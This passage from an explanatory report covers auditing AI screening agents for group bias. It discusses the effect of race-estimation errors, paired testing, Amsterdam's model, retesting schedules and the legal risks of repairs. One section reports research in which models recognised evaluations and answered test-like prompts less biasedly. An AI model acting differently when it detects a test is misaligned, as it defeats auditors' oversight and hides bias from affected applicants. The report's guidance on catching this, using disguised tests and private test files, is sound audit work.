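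An operator can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the errors tend to make disparities look smaller. Suppose the true success rates are 30% for group A and 20% for group B, the groups are the same size, and the method misclassifies 30% of each group. The measured rates are then 27% (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20) and 23% (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30). The ratio of B's rate to A's rises from 0.67 to 0.85, so an agent that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to success. If the method relies on postcodes, which also reflect income, the measured gap could be too large instead.

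Paired tests avoid this problem because the tester assigns the groups. Checking the agent's accuracy still requires data on real people, and in the EU the limits on sensitive data apply. When Lighthouse Reports wanted to check Amsterdam's model, the city found a useful compromise by running the journalists' tests on its own computers and returning only totals. This required trust, and some results didn't match the city's earlier ones, partly because the city hadn't kept good enough records to reproduce how it had divided its data for training and testing.

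### Tests that models recognise, and agents that change

Disguising a test gets harder as models improve. Lukk cites research in which larger models were better at recognising evaluations, and other work in which models gave less biased answers to prompts that looked like tests. An agent with web access can also detect a test by searching for an invented applicant and finding nobody. The operator can supply saved search results instead, but the test then misses one real source of bias, since searches for two different names may turn up different information. To check whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, the operator can run the same files in an obvious and a disguised version. If a gap between groups appears only in the disguised version, the operator should rely on that result.

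New York's yearly audit suits software that rarely changes. An agent's operator may rewrite the prompt every week, and the developer may replace the underlying model. After either change, the earlier results no longer describe the system in use. Repeating the full test after each change would be expensive, but the operator can have the agent rescore a fixed set of files and run the full test only if the gap between groups changes. The operator should keep the files private so that they don't end up in a model's training data.

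Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If an agent has no preference, 12 monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one. The operator should confirm a surprising result on new files before changing anything, but it shouldn't keep retesting until a test shows no preference.

### Fixes that carry their own legal risk

The safest repairs change how the agent treats everyone. An operator can hide names, drop an input that doesn't predict need or job performance, or edit the model internally so that it no longer distinguishes between groups. The operator can then rescore every applicant.

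Adding points to the scores of a group that the agent underrates, or lowering that group's cut-off, is much riskier because both repairs weight people by group membership.

The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to adjusting neutral criteria until the ratio reaches 0.8 if the aim is to alter the racial balance. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that the EEOC's withdrawn guidelines on affirmative action no longer offer a defence. Those guidelines covered race- and sex-conscious measures that an employer took after its own analysis found an adverse impact.

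Reweighting training data, as Amsterdam did, is easier to defend if the developer can document the error that the new weights correct.

Telling an agent in its prompt to "ignore race and sex" may not stop it from weighting people by them, and telling it to "make sure women are well represented" would give a rejected man written evidence for a sex discrimination claim.

Leaving the agent running during the repair is also risky, because the operator now knows about the preference. Until the repaired version passes a new test, trained staff could score the applications without seeing the agent's results.
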